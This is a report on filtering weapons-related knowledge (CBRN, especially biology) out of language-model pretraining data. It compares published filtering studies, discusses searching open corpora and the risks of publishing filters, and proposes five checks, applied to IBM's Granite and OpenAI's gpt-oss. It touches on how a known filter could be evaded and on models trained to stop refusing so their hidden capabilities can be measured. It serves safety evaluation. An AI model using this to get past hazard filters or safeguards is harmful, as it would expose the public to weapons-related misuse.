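| Study | What the researchers removed | Hazard test, without and with the filter | Other abilities |
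|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text close to biothreat knowledge | 43% and 35%, or 36% and 24% with no answer options shown | Average of 56.1% and 55.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | CBRN material | 33.7% and 30.8% | No significant drop at the chosen setting |
| Wallace and colleagues | CBRN material, and about half of several biology datasets | No visible difference from a model without the biology cuts | Similar |
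| Rathi and Radford | Medical text, as a stand-in for hazards | Close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions | No noticeable loss |

O'Brien and colleagues took their questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a public test of knowledge related to weapons. A model can often answer the biology questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer is right 46 per cent of the time, and three existing models all picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions when shown only the answer options. The team therefore reported results on the other 868 separately, and also ran a version in which the model doesn't see the answer options.

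On the 868 questions, the strictest filter removed about 40 per cent of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. When the answer options were not shown, it removed the entire advantage. Average performance on general tests fell by about half a percentage point, though a variant that used the classifier in the last phase of training did slightly better on these tests than the unfiltered model. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. The filtered models also withstood later attempts to restore the missing knowledge much better than models with safeguards added only after pretraining.

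The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. In one test, its list of 6,178 terms caught 98 per cent of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were correct matches. A published sample of the terms includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which also appear in harmless documents. The classifier was meant to keep some of these documents in the training data. Using it throughout training lowered the share of documents removed but gave slightly weaker results on the hazard questions.

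O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. They trained fairly small, text-only models on much less data than commercial developers use. Their test questions cover knowledge that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself, so the results don't directly measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Adding a safeguard after training reduced the filtered models' ability to use dangerous information supplied to them, which is a good argument for combining filtering with such safeguards.

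Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their unfiltered model scored 8.7 percentage points above guessing, and filtering reduced that margin by 2.9 points, or about a third. Results on general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose and code did not fall significantly at the setting they chose, though mathematics results were noisier at other settings. Their reference models scored lower than those of O'Brien and colleagues and had less knowledge to lose, so the two studies don't show which filter was better.

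They also found that a filter's test results can be misleading. They compared six ways of detecting CBRN material on test documents written by a language model. Giving a large model written instructions on what to flag worked best, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a small model trained on labelled examples, which came a close second. When they added the large model as a second check on what the small one had flagged, a model trained on the filtered data performed slightly better on CBRN topics than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test documents were too different from real web pages.

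OpenAI's result is the least encouraging, but it doesn't test the CBRN filters directly. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable closed model for which OpenAI had not made the same cuts to biology data. They first trained both models to stop refusing harmful requests, so that the comparison would show what they could answer. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it didn't, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". However, halving a dataset leaves the other half in the training data, and they don't say whether o4-mini's data had also gone through the CBRN filters. A proper test would compare versions of gpt-oss trained with and without the filters.

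Rathi and Radford's results suggest that better filters could do more. Rathi works at Anthropic, so this is a second source on the company's research in this area, though again not on its products. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping general biology. They stopped the model from learning from individual tokens instead of dropping whole documents, which lets a developer keep the harmless parts of a biology article and exclude the rest.

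An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With filtering by document, the figure was only about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. This trend is somewhat encouraging, but it may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. They also found that a filter with poor labels can still work if the developer sets it to remove more text, though it then removes more harmless text too.

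The practical difficulty is labeling the data accurately. A company with billions of documents has to rely on software to label them, and hazardous biology is harder to define than pornography. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting good labels for a huge corpus as a critical challenge, and explores an alternative to filtering in which developers confine unwanted knowledge to one part of a model during training and then remove that part.

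The experiments give another reason not to treat harmful-content filtering as a substitute for hazard filtering. O'Brien and colleagues examined two small models from another research team, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text. On average, the filtered model was more easily led to give harmful answers when shown examples of them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, and works badly for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. IBM's filter for hate, abuse and profanity targets these general tendencies.

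### Searching a published corpus for what remains

The best argument for openness is that outsiders can search a published corpus for hazardous material the filters missed, instead of relying on the developer's account of what was removed. People outside OpenAI can't search the gpt-oss training data, so they don't know whether the GPT-4o filters caught nearly all the hazardous material or very little.

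Such searches are now practical even for very large collections. For *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues built a searchable index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, the Swiss open model. In one test, they searched in several languages for 17 chemical terms from a book on chemical warfare agents. They argue that careful analysis and curation of training data is the only reliable way to make open-weight models safe.

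Apertus also shows why a search is useful even when a developer has documented its filters. Its developers removed copyrighted material, data from websites that had opted out, certain personal details, and toxic text in nine languages. The process Altemir Mariñas and colleagues describe has no step for weapons-related knowledge, so a search is the natural way to find out how much of it the corpus contains. A developer could also use search tools to clean its data before training. *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes another search engine for collections of this size, suggests retrieving and removing every document that contains a given term.

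A search can prove that the filter missed a detailed weapons recipe, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that no such recipe remains. The index of the Apertus data leaves out more than 40 per cent of the tokens, and a harmful document could be in the missing part. A document could also describe the same method in different words from those searched for. *SoftMatcha* (2025) gives the number of possible paraphrases as one reason why finding all the harmful text in a corpus is difficult. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that links a model's answers to its training data, but the tool finds only word-for-word matches.

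Search terms can also produce too many results. The list of 17 chemicals includes glycerine, common in soap and cosmetics, so most pages that mention it have nothing to do with weapons. Someone has to read the results or train a classifier to read them, which brings back the errors that affected the developer's own filter. The searcher also has to know what to look for, and most buyers don't have specialists who do, though a government department may.

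The hardest problem is that a model can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from occasional quotations in its English training documents. A model could presumably learn something about a hazardous subject in the same way, from passing mentions in documents that no reviewer would think of removing. It might also combine facts from several harmless papers. Searching the corpus can't show whether the model has done either, so somebody has to test the model.

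### Whether publishing a filter helps misuse

Search tools and published filters could also help someone looking for dangerous material. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could make problematic text in the training data easier to find. A published corpus can also preserve material that has become harder to find elsewhere. The book used for the chemical search in the Apertus work had been freely available online until search engines stopped listing it, and Altemir Mariñas and colleagues think that pretraining datasets probably still contain excerpts. They describe their index as, in effect, an offline search engine for the open web.

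This is a reasonable objection to publishing an unfiltered corpus with a good search engine. It is a weaker objection to publishing a corpus that has already been filtered for hazardous material, and weaker still to describing the filter.

The documents a hazard filter removes are its most sensitive output, because sorting them takes expertise and money even if every one was already public. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and questions, which concern fairly harmless knowledge. They kept the documents their own filter removed private as a precaution, although someone with their code and the original web data could probably reconstruct some of the set.

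A full list of terms and thresholds is less sensitive. It could show what the filter missed and help someone write a document that gets past it, which matters if the developer uses the same filter again, as OpenAI did. But a pretraining filter, unlike a filter on a chatbot's answers, runs before anyone uses the model, so a user who knows the rules can't use them to switch it off.

A developer reveals very little of use to an attacker by publishing the category of hazard, the share of documents removed, the filter's error rates and the model's test results. O'Brien and colleagues published all of these, along with 100 of the 6,178 terms, and blacked out the sensitive parts of their prompts. Similarly, experts flagged sensitive questions for removal from the WMDP benchmark, and two more experts checked every question on biology and chemistry. Lawyers then reviewed the benchmark against American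 export controls.

Security can therefore justify keeping some details of a filter private, but not OpenAI's decision to publish so little about the filter for a model that anyone can download. An independent auditor could examine the filter's terms and the removed documents in confidence and publish only the error rates.

### Five checks on a developer's claim

A buyer or regulator who wants to know whether a developer removed hazardous material can ignore the transparency score and check five things.

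1. **The hazard.** The developer should name what it tried to remove, such as methods for making viruses more transmissible. "Harmful content" is too vague.
2. **The filter.** It should explain how the filter works, which data it covered and how much it removed.
3. **The errors.** It should report how much hazardous text the filter missed and how much harmless text it removed, measured on real documents from the corpus. Anthropic's experiment shows why artificial ones aren't enough.
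4. **The data.** Either the corpus is public, or an independent auditor has examined it for this particular hazard.
5. **The base model.** Someone should test the model as it was before the developer taught it to refuse requests, ideally next to an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

The last check is included because a model can refuse questions it is able to answer. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of open-ended biology questions because it refused them. A version that OpenAI trained to comply and to be as capable as possible in biology scored above human experts. A buyer who saw only the zero would have misjudged what the model had learned.

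The table applies the checks to the highest-scoring developer in the Index and to OpenAI, which scored 35.

| Check | IBM, Granite 3.3 | OpenAI, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard named | No | Yes, CBRN and especially biology |
| Filter specified | No hazard filter described | Barely |
| Errors measured | None reported | None reported |
| Data open to inspection | Partly | No |
| Base model tested | No hazard test reported | Partly |

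IBM fails the first three checks. It does better on the fourth, because it names its datasets and an outside auditor has had access to them. But the audit covered how IBM manages AI, and nothing in IBM's report to Stanford CRFM suggests that the auditor looked for weapons-related text.

IBM's openness does let outsiders partly check its data for hazardous material themselves. One of its largest sources is DCLM-Baseline, a public collection of web text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on a closely related version, and their term list flagged 8.42 per cent of the documents, though many of those were false alarms. Still, IBM very likely started with a good deal of text that a hazard filter would have caught, and none of the filters it describes would have removed most of it. Outsiders can conclude this only because IBM named its sources, and they could not reach as useful a conclusion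 about OpenAI's data.

Outsiders could also carry out the fifth check on Granite. The AI2 team ran its own tests of general ability on the base version of Granite 3.3 for the OLMo 3 report, and a department with suitable expertise could test the same model on questions about hazards.

OpenAI passes the first check and little else. It names the subject its filter covers and says where the filter came from, but gives no figures that would let an outsider judge it. OpenAI did test the model thoroughly. Wallace and colleagues used versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more sets of questions. But these tests measured the model's capabilities, and OpenAI had no unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison.

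On SecureBio's tests, the version trained to be as capable as possible did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. DeepSeek's model had not gone through the same extra training, so the comparison provides little evidence about filtering. The scores do show that a model with a documented hazard filter can still do well on biology tests.

The department should treat both models as if they had learned everything they could from the published science, until a test shows otherwise. For Granite, it could run that test itself or ask IBM to do so. For gpt-oss, it should ask OpenAI what share of documents the filter removed and what the filter's error rates were, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. O'Brien and colleagues met almost all of these standards with a $476,000 computing contract that covered all their pretraining runs. Repeating the full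 comparison for a much larger model would cost far more, but IBM and OpenAI could afford to measure a filter's errors and publish them.
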